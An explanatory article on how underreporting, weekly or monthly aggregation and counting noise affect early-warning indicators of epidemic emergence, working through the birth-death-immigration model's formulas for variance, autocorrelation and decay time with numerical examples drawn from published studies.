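# How underreporting, aggregation and noisy case counts limit early warning of epidemics

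## The epidemic threshold, slowing down and the path from infection to case report

Some infectious diseases cause cases in a human population but cannot sustain themselves there. People catch avian influenza from poultry, or bring measles home from a country where the virus circulates, and infect a few others before the disease disappears again. Researchers look for changes in the statistics of such cases that could give early warning that a disease is getting closer to spreading by itself. If these changes are reliable, a health authority could vaccinate before a large outbreak instead of during it. The theory assumes a full count of infected people at every moment, but health authorities have only case reports, which are weekly or monthly totals of the infections that somebody noticed, tested and reported.

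### The reproduction number and its threshold

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of new infections that one infected individual causes. Epidemiologists call it R₀ when nobody in the population is immune and the effective reproduction number when some people are; R without a subscript covers both. The epidemic threshold is R = 1. Below it, each generation of infections is on average smaller than the last, and every chain of infection ends. Above it, a chain can grow into a large outbreak, although some chains still die out by chance.

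How long the chains are below the threshold follows from a short sum, which Mummah, Hoff and colleagues (2020), in *Controlling emerging zoonoses at the animal-human interface*, set out for diseases that cross from animals to people. One imported infection causes R further infections on average, those cause R² more, and so on, so the average chain, counting its first case, has

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

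members. That is 2 cases at R = 0.5, 10 at R = 0.9 and 20 at R = 0.95. A rise in R from 0.5 to 0.6 adds half a case to the average chain, and a rise from 0.8 to 0.9 adds five. Because exactly one case in each chain came from outside, the share of all cases that people caught from other people is R itself. The estimates that Mummah and colleagues collected run from 0.05–0.2 for H5N1 avian influenza, through 0.45 for the coronavirus disease MERS and 0.48 for Nipah virus, to 0.73 for Lassa fever. Measles in places that have eliminated it has an R of about 0.45. An imported case of MERS therefore leads to fewer than two cases in all, and one of Lassa fever to nearly four.

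Epidemiologists call these "stuttering chains". Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith (2013) note in *Inference of R₀ and Transmission Heterogeneity* that such chains also occur in diseases close to eradication, such as smallpox in the 1960s and 1970s, and in drug-resistant infections that pass between hospital patients.

R can rise gradually when a virus adapts to human hosts or evades existing immunity, or when the number of people without immunity grows. *Anticipating the emergence of infectious diseases* (Brett, Drake and Rohani, 2017) gives monkeypox and measles as examples of growing numbers of people without immunity. Early warning depends on R starting below 1 and rising slowly. With Ebola virus there is no such rise to detect, because estimates of its R₀ have consistently been above 1.

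### Slowing down in the simplest model

A stable system returns to its normal state after a disturbance, but it recovers more slowly as it nears the threshold where it loses stability. This is called critical slowing down, and ecologists and climate scientists studied it before epidemiologists did. For a disease below the epidemic threshold, the disturbance is a cluster of imported cases, and the recovery time is how long the resulting chains of transmission take to die out.

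The birth-death-immigration model makes this exact. In this random process, infections arrive from outside at rate ν, each infected individual infects others at rate λ, and each stops being infectious at rate η, through recovery, isolation or death. Individuals are infectious for 1/η on average, so R = λ/η. The notation follows *Disentangling reporting and disease transmission* (O'Dea and Drake, 2018).

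Let m be the expected prevalence, the expected number of people infected at one moment. Per unit of time, imported cases add ν infections, transmission adds λm, and ηm infections end. When λ is below η, m settles where gains and losses balance, at m = ν/(η − λ). If a few extra imported cases raise m above this level by x, the excess shrinks at the rate (η − λ)x, and a fraction e^(−(η − λ)t) of it remains after time t. The decay time is 1/(η − λ). As λ approaches η, new infections replace almost every infection that ends, so the excess shrinks more slowly and the decay time grows without limit.

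The variance follows from a similar balance. Each arrival, transmission or removal changes the count by one, and together these events add variance at a rate of ν + λm + ηm. The pull back towards the average removes variance at a rate of 2(η − λ) times its current value. Setting the two rates equal gives a variance of νη/(η − λ)². The mean therefore grows as 1/(1 − R) and the variance as 1/(1 − R)². The lag-1 autocorrelation, the correlation between each count and the one before it, equals the fraction of an excess that survives from one count to the next.

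Take an importation rate of one infection per week and an average infection of one week (ν = η = 1), with prevalence counted once a week and without error:

| Statistic of the number infected | Formula | λ = 0.5 (R = 0.5) | λ = 0.9 (R = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | ν/(η − λ) | 2 | 10 |
| Variance | νη/(η − λ)² | 4 | 100 |
| Lag-1 autocorrelation (counts a time δ apart) | e^(−(η − λ)δ) | 0.61 | 0.90 |
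| Decay time | 1/(η − λ) | 2 weeks | 10 weeks |

If ten extra infections arrive at once, between one and two of the excess remain after four weeks at λ = 0.5, and nearly seven remain at λ = 0.9. The standard deviation equals the mean in both columns, so their ratio, the coefficient of variation, stays at 1 all the way to the threshold and gives no warning.

Brett and colleagues attribute the slowing to the length of the transmission chains. Even at R = 0.9, a little over half of the imported cases in this model recover before infecting anyone. The average of ten cases per chain comes from occasional long chains, and while one lasts, each week's count resembles the previous week's. The population is free of infection a quarter of the time at λ = 0.5 and about 8% of the time at λ = 0.9.

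O'Dea and Drake raise the objection that, with perfect counts, the mean alone would seem to be enough, without more elaborate statistics. One answer is that the mean rises with the importation rate ν as well as with R. If λ stays at 0.5 and five infections arrive per week, the mean is again 10, as it was near the threshold, but the decay time is still two weeks and the autocorrelation still 0.61. The variance also rises with both ν and R, whereas autocorrelation and decay time depend only on how fast infections spread and end.

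The model assumes that susceptible people never run out, and its formulas hold only while λ changes very little during a typical infection. Brett and colleagues compared the formulas with simulations in which infection leaves people temporarily immune, which reduces the number who are susceptible. The indicators responded much more weakly in a population of 100, but in a population of a million they remained informative for every duration of immunity tested.

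Variance can also rise without any threshold nearby. *Critical-like growth in non-critical transitions* (Looker, Rock and Dyson, 2026) studies models that track susceptible as well as infected people. The two numbers affect each other unequally, so a disturbance can grow for a while before it fades, even in a stable system. The birth-death-immigration model, which tracks one number, omits this effect. In a systematic review, *The potential of resilience indicators to anticipate infectious disease outbreaks* (Delecroix, van Nes and colleagues, 2023), 36 of 37 studies detected significant slowing down before a transition. Of the 37, 21 used simulated data and 16 used real data. This count concerns series that did reach a transition, so finding out how often the same statistics rise in series that never reach one requires a separate comparison.

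### Computing an indicator from one series

The formulas describe averages over many hypothetical repetitions of the same epidemic. A health authority has only one series of counts, so analysts use a moving window instead. They compute the variance or autocorrelation of, say, the latest 52 weekly counts, then move the window forward a week and repeat. This produces an early warning indicator with one value per week. Before computing the variance, they usually subtract a moving average so that a slow rise in the mean does not inflate it.

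A backward window covers only data up to a given date, while a centred window covers data on both sides of it. Brett, O'Dea and colleagues (2018), in *Anticipating epidemic transitions with imperfect data*, used centred windows of up to 69 counts. These work for past or simulated data, but real-time monitoring requires a backward window, such as the 52-week window O'Dea and Drake used.

The window width is a compromise between lag and noise. In the 2017 simulations of Brett and colleagues, R rose from 0 to 2 over ten years, so a 100-week window mixed counts from values of R that differed by 0.38, and the indicators lagged behind their true values. Narrow windows give noisy values, and slowing down makes this worse. By the usual formula for correlated data, n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) with ρ the lag-1 autocorrelation, 52 weekly counts carry as much information about a mean as about 13 independent counts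 at λ = 0.5, and fewer than 3 at λ = 0.9. In one set of simulations, a variance of 40 was compatible with any R between about 0.8 and 1.1. Brett and colleagues concluded that a single reading gives little information about R and that a sequence of readings is necessary.

To measure the trend in such a sequence, most researchers use Kendall's tau. It is the number of pairs of points in which the later value is higher, minus the number in which it is lower, divided by the total number of pairs. The series 2, 3, 5, 4 has six pairs, five rising and one falling, so tau is 4/6, or 0.67. A steady rise gives 1 and a steady fall −1. Southall, Brett and colleagues (2021), in *Early warning signals of infectious disease transitions*, point out that tau describes the whole period the analyst chose, so an indicator that climbs quickly and then slips back a little can score zero or less. In one study they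 review, variance and autocorrelation became predictive only two years before the transition, and someone watching in real time would not know when those two years had begun.

A high tau alone is weak evidence, because neighbouring windows share almost all their counts and an indicator can drift upwards for months by chance. Researchers therefore simulate two groups of series, one where R climbs to 1 and one where it does not, and compute tau for each series. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen emerging series has a higher tau than a randomly chosen non-emerging one. If three emerging series have taus of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1 and three others have 0.3, 0 and −0.2, the emerging series has the higher tau in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 0.89. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. A value well below 0.5 is also informative, because it means a falling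 indicator accompanies emergence.

The choice of the non-emerging group affects the result a good deal. In their 2018 study, Brett and colleagues raised R from 0 to 1 over 20 years and compared this with a disease that never spreads between people, running 1,000 simulations of each. Most indicators, computed from perfect counts of infected people, separated the two groups almost without error. Brett and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is easy, but they found no qualitative difference when they repeated it with R constant at 0.5.

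Arnold and Ferrari (2025), in *Diagnostic Uncertainty Limits the Potential of Early Warning Signals*, tested early warning signals on a harder task. They simulated 100 pairs of measles time series in a population of 500,000. Both simulations in a pair had the same high vaccination coverage for five years. Coverage of newborns then fell to between 60% and 80% in one and stayed high in the other, where R could still rise slowly but stayed below 1. Both series ended when R reached 1 in the simulation with reduced coverage. With monthly totals, a backward window of 52 weeks and a perfect diagnostic test, the best indicators, variance and autocovariance (the autocorrelation before division by the variance), reached the equivalent of an AUC of 0.70. The lag-1 autocorrelation reached 0.62. The two studies differ in several ways, so the gap between their results has no single explanation, but the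 second is closer to what a surveillance office would face.

An AUC also summarizes how a method performs across many simulated epidemics, but a health office needs a yes-or-no answer about a single one. Arnold and Ferrari raised a flag whenever an indicator exceeded a chosen share of its own past values, and sounded an alarm after several flags in a row. The sensitivity of such a rule is the share of emerging series that trigger the alarm, and its specificity is the share of other series that do not. Stricter settings raise specificity but lower sensitivity.

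### From an infection to a case report

The case counts used in these calculations depend on what happens between infection and report. For example, a traveller returns with an infection and passes it to a colleague, who shows no symptoms for some days. The incubation period varies from person to person, so the date the colleague falls ill only roughly indicates the date of infection. If the colleague never develops symptoms, the infection will probably go unrecorded, which is the first way a case can be missed.

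An infected person who falls ill may stay at home, and the case then goes unrecorded. People's readiness to see a doctor can also change, for instance when a disease is in the news, and this changes the share of cases that reach the records. The doctor may not take a specimen, or the specimen may not go to a laboratory that can identify the pathogen. The test can miss the infection, or it can be positive for someone who has a different disease with a similar rash, as happens between measles and rubella. Once a case is confirmed, health workers trace the patient's contacts, and the patient's family become more likely to be diagnosed than strangers with the same illness. Reports therefore come in clusters and vary more than they would if each case were reported independently, which statisticians call overdispersion.

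Someone then has to notify the authorities, which takes time, and clerical errors can remove or add cases. Many diseases do not have to be reported. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) dropped mumps from its weekly report in 2002 after years of few cases, and restored it after a series of large outbreaks, notably in the Midwest in 2006. Finally, the authority adds the case to a weekly or monthly total, which erases the order of events within that period.

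Reed, Angulo and colleagues (2009), in *Estimates of the Prevalence of Pandemic (H1N1) 2009, United States, April–July 2009*, used estimates of most of these steps to work back from 43,677 laboratory-confirmed cases to the number of people who fell ill. Of people ill with influenza but not in hospital, 42–58% sought care, and 19–34% of those gave a specimen. Laboratories received 20–30% of the specimens for confirmation until 12 May, and 5–15% afterwards, when new guidance concentrated testing on hospital patients. The test detected 90–100% of infections, and 95–100% of confirmed cases reached the CDC. At the middle of each range, of 1,000 people who fell ill in June and were not hospitalised, 500 would have seen a doctor, about 130 would have given a specimen, 13 would have had it sent for confirmation, and 12 would have been reported as cases.

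Reed and colleagues estimated that each reported case over the whole period represented about 79 people with symptoms, with a 90% range of 47 to 148. The figure was 33 before the change in guidance and 84 after it, so the same epidemic would have produced fewer than half as many reports after the change. These estimates are rough because the surveys covered only a few states, one university and one city, and the researchers had to assume what share of confirmed cases reached the CDC. They also left out infections without symptoms. Reporting is more complete for some other diseases, such as measles, for which estimates put the share of US cases reported at around 45%.

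The theory relies on the number of people infected at each moment. Calculating this number requires knowing when every infection began and ended, but a case report gives only one date during the illness. Because incubation and the onset of symptoms vary, as Brett and colleagues observe in the 2018 paper, even complete case reports are not enough to reconstruct the number infected. Southall and colleagues find direct counts of prevalence only in closed settings, such as hospital wards, and in occasional surveys that test a sample of the population. A ward is too small to represent a country, and occasional surveys do not provide the regular series needed to calculate an autocorrelation.

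O'Dea and Drake therefore change the model so that a weekly report is the number of removals in that week. A removal, which occurs at rate η, is the moment when someone stops transmitting. A case report roughly marks that moment, because health workers tell diagnosed patients to avoid other people.

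## Adding cases up by the week or month

Someone who is infectious for three weeks appears in three successive weekly counts of the infected, but in only one weekly total of case reports. Successive counts of the infected are therefore similar partly because they include the same people. Successive totals of case reports have nobody in common, and Southall and colleagues point out in their 2021 review that they are related only through the number infected. When many people are infected, many cases are reported that week, and those who are still infectious, together with the people they infect, lead to more reports the week after. This link is weaker than the one between counts that include the same people, so totals have a lower lag-1 autocorrelation than counts of the infected.

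### The formulas for complete totals

O'Dea and Drake find the statistics of a total by tracking how many people are infectious now and how many removals have occurred since the reporting period began. Each removal lowers the first number by one and raises the second by one. The rates of importation, transmission and removal give an equation for the probability of every combination of the two numbers, and its solution gives the average, variance and correlations of the total. The solution holds when λ is below η and the process has settled into a steady state.

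Let n be the number of removals in a period of length T, and M its average:

M = ηT × ν/(η − λ)

The average number infected is ν/(η − λ), and each infected person is removed at rate η over a period of length T. With full reporting, M is therefore the average number infected multiplied by ηT, the length of the period measured in average durations of infection.

The other formulas depend on how long the reporting period is compared with the decay time. Let x = (η − λ)T be the number of decay times in one period, and let q = (1 − e^(−x))/x. If a few extra infections are present at the start of a period, q is the share of that excess still present on average during the period. It is close to 1 for a short period and close to 0 for a very long one. (O'Dea and Drake write γ for x/2, and their expressions are equivalent to these.)

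The normalised second factorial moment, F, is the average of n(n − 1) divided by M²:

F = 1 + (λ/ν) × 2(1 − q)/x

The product n(n − 1) is the number of ordered pairs of cases in the same period. If the cases were unrelated, its average would be M² and F would be 1. Cases in the same chain tend to fall close together in time, which produces extra pairs. The factor λ/ν is the ratio of transmission, which lengthens chains, to importation, which starts unrelated ones. The factor 2(1 − q)/x is 1 for a very short period and shrinks as the period lengthens, because two cases in a long period are on average further apart and less closely related. As T shrinks to zero, F approaches 1 + λ/ν, which is also the value of F for the number of people infected at one moment.

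The variance follows directly:

variance = M + M²(F − 1)

If cases were unrelated, the variance would be M. The remaining variance, M²(F − 1), comes from the rise and fall of the number infected.

The correlation between one total and the next is

lag-1 autocorrelation = M² × (λ/ν) × q² / variance

One factor of q comes from averaging over the earlier period and the other from averaging over the later one. The counting noise M appears in the variance but not in the numerator, because chance variation in one period's count does not affect the next. Each additional period between two totals multiplies the correlation by e^(−x). The importation rate cancels out, as it did for the number infected, but F falls when importation increases.

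With η = ν = 1 per week, λ = 0.5 and weekly totals, x = 0.5, q = 0.787 and M = 2. F is 1 + 0.5 × 2 × 0.213/0.5, or 1.43, and the variance is 2 + 4 × 0.43, or 3.7. The lag-1 autocorrelation is 4 × 0.5 × 0.619/3.7, or 0.33. The table gives results for the other totals, calculated the same way, next to the values for the number infected.

| λ | Data | Mean | Normalised second factorial moment | Variance | Lag-1 autocorrelation |
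|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Number infected, counted weekly | 2 | 1.50 | 4 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | Weekly totals | 2 | 1.43 | 3.7 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | Four-weekly totals | 8 | 1.28 | 26 | 0.23 |
| 0.9 | Number infected, counted weekly | 10 | 1.90 | 100 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | Weekly totals | 10 | 1.87 | 97 | 0.84 |
| 0.9 | Four-weekly totals | 40 | 1.79 | 1,306 | 0.75 |

O'Dea and Drake checked their formulas against simulations for 20 sets of randomly chosen parameters, with R between 0.05 and 0.95. They ran 100,000 simulations for each set, and the simulated and calculated values agreed closely.

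Weekly totals have nearly the same mean and variance as the number infected, because the average infection in this example also lasts a week. Their autocorrelation is much lower than that of the number infected at λ = 0.5, but only a little lower at λ = 0.9. Every statistic in the table rises towards the threshold in every kind of data. The coefficient of variation gives no warning when computed from the number infected and stays almost flat in weekly totals, but it rises from 0.64 to 0.90 in four-weekly totals.

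However, the autocorrelation and variance of weekly totals cannot be compared directly with those of four-weekly totals. If an authority changed from weekly to four-weekly reports while λ stayed at 0.9, the autocorrelation would drop from 0.84 to 0.75 and the variance would rise thirteenfold, even though the disease had not changed. An analyst would have to convert the older reports to four-weekly totals before looking for a trend.

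The decay time is an exception in principle. O'Dea and Drake show that correlations between totals fade at the same rate as correlations between counts of the infected, so both have the same decay time. The usual estimate, however, differs between the two. Brett and colleagues compute the decay time as −T divided by the logarithm of the lag-1 autocorrelation. This is correct for counts of the infected, whose correlation starts at 1 and then fades, but counting noise has already reduced the correlation between totals at the first lag. At λ = 0.9, where the true decay time is 10 weeks, this estimator gives 5.7 weeks from weekly totals and 13.9 from four-weekly totals, even with unlimited data. At λ = 0.5, it gives 0.9 and 2.7 weeks instead of 2. The estimate still rises towards the threshold, so its trend remains usable. To estimate the decay time itself, an analyst would have to compare correlations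 at two or more lags.

### How long the period should be

Brett and colleagues recommend a reporting period longer than the serial interval for indicators that depend on the correlation between neighbouring counts. They speculate that with a shorter period, successive cases in a chain of transmission are less likely to fall into neighbouring reports. If a person falls ill twelve days after the person who infected them, a weekly series will often have an empty week between the two cases, while a two-weekly series will usually have them in the same total or in neighbouring ones.

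The next table uses the formulas to quantify part of this argument for an infection that lasts a week on average, with full reporting. It also gives the number of totals in a one-year window.

| Reporting period | Lag-1 autocorrelation at R = 0.5 | Lag-1 autocorrelation at R = 0.9 | Totals in a one-year window |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 0.12 | 0.56 | 365 |
| One week | 0.33 | 0.84 | 52 |
| Four weeks | 0.23 | 0.75 | 13 |
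| Thirteen weeks | 0.07 | 0.46 | 4 |

The autocorrelation of case totals is highest when the reporting period is between one and one and a half times the average duration of infection. It is lower for daily totals, which are small and dominated by counting noise, and for quarterly totals, because most chains of transmission begin and end within a single quarter. For an infection that lasts four weeks, weekly totals have autocorrelations of 0.18 at R = 0.5 and 0.68 at R = 0.9. Adding the weekly reports into four-weekly totals would strengthen the signal, raising these values to 0.33 and 0.84.

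An early warning depends on how much the correlation differs between the two values of R, and this difference is about 0.5 for both weekly and four-weekly totals. When the true correlation is low, the random error of an estimated correlation is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of points, or 0.14 for a year of 52 weekly totals and 0.28 for 13 four-weekly totals. For a week-long infection, four-weekly totals therefore double the error without increasing the difference. Daily totals give many more points, but these add little information near the threshold, because at R = 0.9 a year contains only about five decay times, however short the counting interval.

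Brett and colleagues judged that the gain from longer periods outweighs the loss of data points. However, their main simulations used windows with the same number of counts for weekly and monthly data, so a monthly window covered nearly six years and a weekly one about sixteen months. This spared the monthly series most of the disadvantage of having fewer data points. Their qualitative findings did not change when they used windows of equal duration. This supports their recommendation for a disease that emerges over 20 years, as theirs did, but a six-year window would not fit a disease that emerges over three years.

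Delecroix and colleagues give the opposite advice in their guide for practitioners. They say the interval between data points should be shorter than the infectious period, and at one point they cite Brett and colleagues for this. The advice is sound for counts of people infected at a given time, since the autocorrelation of these counts rises as the interval shrinks. But it fails for case totals, because a shorter period also means fewer cases in each total and relatively more counting noise.

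In both the model here and the one Brett and colleagues simulated, people can infect others as soon as they catch the disease. Real infections have a latent period, which makes weeks without cases between links in a chain of transmission more common than in either model. Measles and whooping cough have serial intervals longer than a week, while those of influenza and SARS are shorter, so weekly reports would suit influenza better than measles. For HIV, where years can pass between one infection and the next, Brett and colleagues expect the correlation-based indicators to be unreliable.

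A fast epidemic also limits how long the aggregation period can be. *Identifying COVID-19 peaks using early warning signals* covers case numbers in English local authorities between June 2020 and December 2021, when waves followed each other within months. Windows of 10, 14 or 30 days gave smoother indicators than a seven-day window but erased some of the spikes that might have marked a coming transition. The researchers chose seven days, so weekly totals would have left only one number in each window. Autocorrelation was noisy in every local authority, so they relied on the variance and its changes.

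### Why the variance can fall

The birth-death-immigration model describes a disease that is not yet established. In *Prospects for detecting early warning signals in discrete event sequence data*, Southall, Tildesley and Dyson (2020) wanted a theory that also covers an established disease on its way to elimination, where R falls below 1. They treat incidence as a Poisson process, in which events occur independently of each other at a given rate. The rate here is the expected number of new infections per day, which depends on how many people are infected and how many are susceptible. In a Poisson process, the number of events in a period has a variance equal to its mean.

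The mean and variance of the number of new cases rise before emergence and fall before elimination. The variance of the number infected, by contrast, rises as either transition approaches because of critical slowing down.

One of their simulated diseases spreads in a population of 10,000, with infections that last five days on average and no immunity after recovery. At R₀ = 5 it settles at 8,000 people infected and 1,600 new infections a day, and at R₀ = 1.1 at about 900 infected and 180 new infections a day. The Poisson account therefore predicts that the variance of daily incidence falls from 1,600 to about 180. But over the same range, the variance of the number infected rises from 2,000 to about 9,100 under the standard formula, the population divided by R₀.

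The simulations showed the same pattern. In 500 runs of each scenario, the variance of daily incidence fell as reduced contact or vaccination drove the disease towards elimination, and rose as increasing transmission brought it closer to emergence. Before elimination, the trend in variance separated these runs almost perfectly from runs with a constant R₀, whether the data were incidence or the number infected, but variance fell for incidence and rose for the number infected. An analyst who mistook daily case reports for prevalence would therefore expect variance to rise before elimination, when it would actually fall.

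Southall and colleagues infer that the rising variance of incidence before emergence may result from counting rather than critical slowing down. The exact formulas can test this because, in the steady state, the birth-death-immigration process has the same statistics when run backwards in time, so new infections in a period have the same distribution as removals. As λ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the mean weekly total rises from 2 to 10 and the exact variance from 3.7 to 97. The variance of a Poisson process equals its mean, so the rising mean accounts for only 8 of the increase of 93. Nearly all the rest comes from fluctuations in the number infected, which chains of transmission make larger and slower near the threshold.

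The Poisson approximation does better in the conditions that Southall and colleagues simulated, with daily totals of an infection that lasts five days. The exact formulas give a variance for these totals of 1.3 times the mean at R = 0.6 and 2.8 times at R = 0.9. Southall and colleagues report that the approximation works well for their parameters with totals over up to three days. When the reporting period, T, is shorter than the decay time, the variance from counting noise grows in proportion to T, while the variance from fluctuations in the number infected grows nearly as T². The approximation gets worse as the reporting period lengthens. The fall in variance before elimination that they demonstrated with daily totals may therefore be weaker or absent in the monthly reports that many authorities publish.

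Southall and colleagues propose using the rate of incidence instead, which is the expected number of new infections per day at each moment. It follows the number infected, so it slows down as the threshold approaches, and in theory its variance rises before emergence and before elimination through reduced contact. The rate cannot be observed directly, so they estimate it by averaging daily counts over a moving 30-day window. The estimate worked well for emergence. For elimination, its variance peaked near the threshold as predicted, but earlier on it did not match the theoretical size with any window from 10 to 125 days. They attribute the error to the fast simulated decline, because R₀ fell from 5 to 0 in 500 days and each window mixed very different levels of incidence. The estimate moved closer to the theory when the decline was slower. When vaccination caused the elimination, even the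 true rate gave little warning, since its variance rose only slightly before the threshold and Kendall's tau was −1.

A 30-day moving average is a 30-day total divided by 30, so it is a form of aggregation with overlapping periods. Like longer totals, it works because counting noise averages out while the slower fluctuations in the number infected remain. In the weekly example at λ = 0.5, these fluctuations account for 46% of the variance in weekly totals and 69% in four-weekly totals. However, neighbouring values of the average share 29 of their 30 days, so its lag-1 autocorrelation is close to 1 for any series.

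### The same cases in shorter and longer totals

Brett and colleagues took weekly measles reports from California in the years before an outbreak and added them up into two-weekly and four-weekly totals. They then computed the variance of each series in a moving two-year window, which held about 100 weekly, 50 two-weekly or 25 four-weekly counts. The variance differed between the three series, as the formulas predict, but so did its trend as measured by Kendall's tau. When cases are rare, the trend can therefore depend on the length of the counting period, which has nothing to do with transmission. We cannot tell from a single set of reports which of the three trends was closest to the truth.

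Results for whooping cough in the United States were steadier. In the 2021 review, Southall and colleagues took 203 monthly counts for Vermont, the state with the heaviest burden between 1992 and 2007, and added them up over periods from two months to five years. The length of the period barely affected the trend in the variance, but the width of the moving window affected it strongly. Tau was near 1 with windows between 15% and 55% of the length of the series, and near −1 with wider windows. In Mississippi, which had the lightest burden, the length of the period again made little difference, but changing how the average was subtracted before computing the variance could turn a rising indicator into a falling one.

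This robustness means less for the longest periods, because five-year totals reduce 203 months to three numbers, and tau can then take only four values. For the shorter periods, the number of cases is a likely reason for the difference from California. Vermont had a large and sustained increase in whooping cough, and its variance climbed from 1995 to 2003. Any reasonable grouping of the months would preserve that trend. Measles was rare in California, and a few clusters can dominate the variance when cases are few. The result then depends partly on whether a cluster falls within one four-week total or is split between two.

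For some diseases, researchers cannot choose the period over which cases are added up. The World Health Organization publishes yearly totals for the neglected tropical diseases that it aims to eliminate by 2030. For one of them, human African trypanosomiasis (sleeping sickness), detailed local figures go back only to 2000. Southall and colleagues leave open how frequent reports must be for early warning indicators to work, and whether 100 months of monthly totals are more useful than 100 weeks of weekly ones. In the birth-death-immigration model with full reporting, the longer record has a clear advantage near the threshold. At R = 0.9 and with infections lasting one week on average, 100 months contain more than 40 decay times, compared with ten in 100 weeks.

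## A low but steady reporting rate

The totals in the previous section included every removal, but surveillance systems miss many of them. In the simplest model, each case enters the reports with probability ξ, independently of the others, which statisticians call binomial thinning. Here ξ is constant from week to week, because a changing rate can imitate an approaching threshold and needs separate treatment. Since thinning only removes cases, O'Dea and Drake consider it suitable for diseases whose diagnostic test rarely gives a false positive. The independence assumption is more doubtful. Bracher and Held (2020) point out in *A marginal moment matching approach for fitting endemic-epidemic models* that certain doctors and hospitals systematically fail to report, so their cases go missing together.

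### What thinning does to each statistic

If the true total averages M cases per period, the reported total averages ξM. The normalised second factorial moment, F, does not change. It is the average number of ordered pairs of cases in the same period, divided by the square of the mean. A pair appears in the reports with probability ξ², because both cases must be reported, so the average number of pairs and the square of the mean are both multiplied by ξ².

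The variance of the reports is

variance = ξM + ξ²M²(F − 1)

As ξ falls, the second term, which reflects the rise and fall of the number infected, shrinks faster than the counting noise in the first. With η = ν = 1 per week, raising λ from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies the mean of fully reported weekly totals by 5 and their variance by 26. If only one case in a hundred is reported, the variance grows by a factor of only 5.4, so it provides almost no information beyond the mean.

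The coin tosses for this week's cases have no bearing on those for next week's, so the covariance between neighbouring totals shrinks by exactly ξ². Dividing it by the variance gives

lag-1 autocorrelation = (λ/ν)q² / (F − 1 + 1/(ξM))

The reporting probability appears only in the last term of the denominator, which is 1 divided by the average number of reports per period. For λ = 0.9 and weekly totals, the numerator is 0.815, F − 1 is 0.871 and M is 10. With full reporting, the autocorrelation is 0.815/0.971, or 0.84. With one case in ten reported, the last term grows from 0.1 to 1, and the autocorrelation falls to 0.815/1.871, or 0.44. The table gives the autocorrelation for other reporting probabilities and for four-weekly totals.

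| Reporting probability ξ | Average reports per week at λ = 0.9 | Weekly totals, λ = 0.5 | Weekly totals, λ = 0.9 | Four-weekly totals, λ = 0.5 | Four-weekly totals, λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.33 | 0.84 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.22 | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.59 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.19 |

It would be natural to conclude that a place with more imported cases, and so more reports, suffers less from underreporting. In this model it does not. Ten times as many importations give ten times as many reports, but they also dilute the clustering of cases, so F − 1 falls to a tenth as well. Dividing the formula through by λ/ν makes the importation rate disappear:

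lag-1 autocorrelation = q² / (2(1 − q)/x + (1 − R)/(ξλT))

Thinning acts through the term (1 − R)/(ξλT), which vanishes as R approaches 1. The autocorrelation therefore rises to 1 at the threshold however few cases are reported, but with poor reporting most of the rise comes when R is already close to 1. The autocorrelation of weekly totals reaches 0.46 at R = 0.91 if one case in ten is reported, but not until R is nearly 0.99 if one in a hundred is.

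### Adding up the weeks that remain

Four-weekly totals do worse than weekly ones when reporting is complete and better when one case in ten is reported. At λ = 0.9 and ξ = 0.1, a week contains one report on average and a four-week period contains four, so the last term of the first formula, 1/(ξM), falls from 1 to 0.25. The longer period also lowers q² from 0.91 to 0.68, because fluctuations average out within the period, but this effect is smaller, so the autocorrelation rises from 0.44 to 0.59. The best period for this disease is about three and a half weeks at this reporting rate and a little over one week when every case is reported.

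*Detecting critical slowing down in high-dimensional epidemiological systems* added up its simulated weekly counts into four-weekly totals because an earlier study with imperfect data had found these more robust. At ξ = 0.1, adding up the counts this way widens the gap between the autocorrelations at λ = 0.5 and λ = 0.9 from 0.38 to 0.53, but it doubles the random error, from about 0.14 to 0.28 for a year of data. Roughly judged by the size of the gap relative to the error, the weekly series is still better. Four-weekly totals overtake it only when reporting falls to about 3%, and at that rate neither gap is much larger than the error.

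### Two quantities called decay time

Brett and colleagues calculate the decay time from the lag-1 autocorrelation alone. With weekly totals, counting noise already makes this estimate too low, and underreporting lowers it further. At λ = 0.9, where the true decay time is 10 weeks, the estimate is 5.7 weeks with full reporting, 3.7 weeks when half the cases are reported, 1.2 weeks when a tenth are, and less than three days when one in a hundred is. When a tenth of cases are reported (ξ = 0.1), four-weekly totals raise the estimate to 7.5 weeks, but this is partly luck, since the same totals gave 13.9 weeks with full reporting.

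O'Dea and Drake use "decay time" to describe how quickly the correlation shrinks from one lag to the next, which thinning does not change. With full reporting, the correlations between weekly totals one, two, three and four weeks apart are 0.84, 0.76, 0.69 and 0.62. With a tenth of cases reported, they are 0.44, 0.39, 0.36 and 0.32. Thinning multiplies all four by 0.52, so both sequences shrink by 9.5% per week, a decay time of 10 weeks. An analyst can therefore estimate the decay time without knowing ξ by fitting b × e^(−k/τ) to the correlations at several lags k. The fitted b accounts for the reduction from thinning, and τ gives the decay time.

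Wilting and Priesemann (2016), in *Inferring collective dynamical states from widely unobserved systems*, proved that such a fit converges on the correct value as the series gets longer. They studied recordings of brain activity, where electrodes pick up a few cells out of millions, but the same mathematics applies to missed infections. In one of their simulated networks, each active unit activated 0.9 others on average. The lag-1 method estimated this number as 0.31 when they sampled 10% of the units and 0.05 when they sampled 1%, so a network fairly close to instability looked almost random. A longer series would not have helped, because the error comes from the sampling itself. The fit over several lags was correct even with a single sampled unit.

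Wilting and Priesemann repeated the test with real case reports. Measles reporting in Germany is thought to be nearly complete, and both methods gave the same result on the full weekly series. When they deleted cases at random, the lag-1 estimate dropped severely, but the estimate from several lags did not change.

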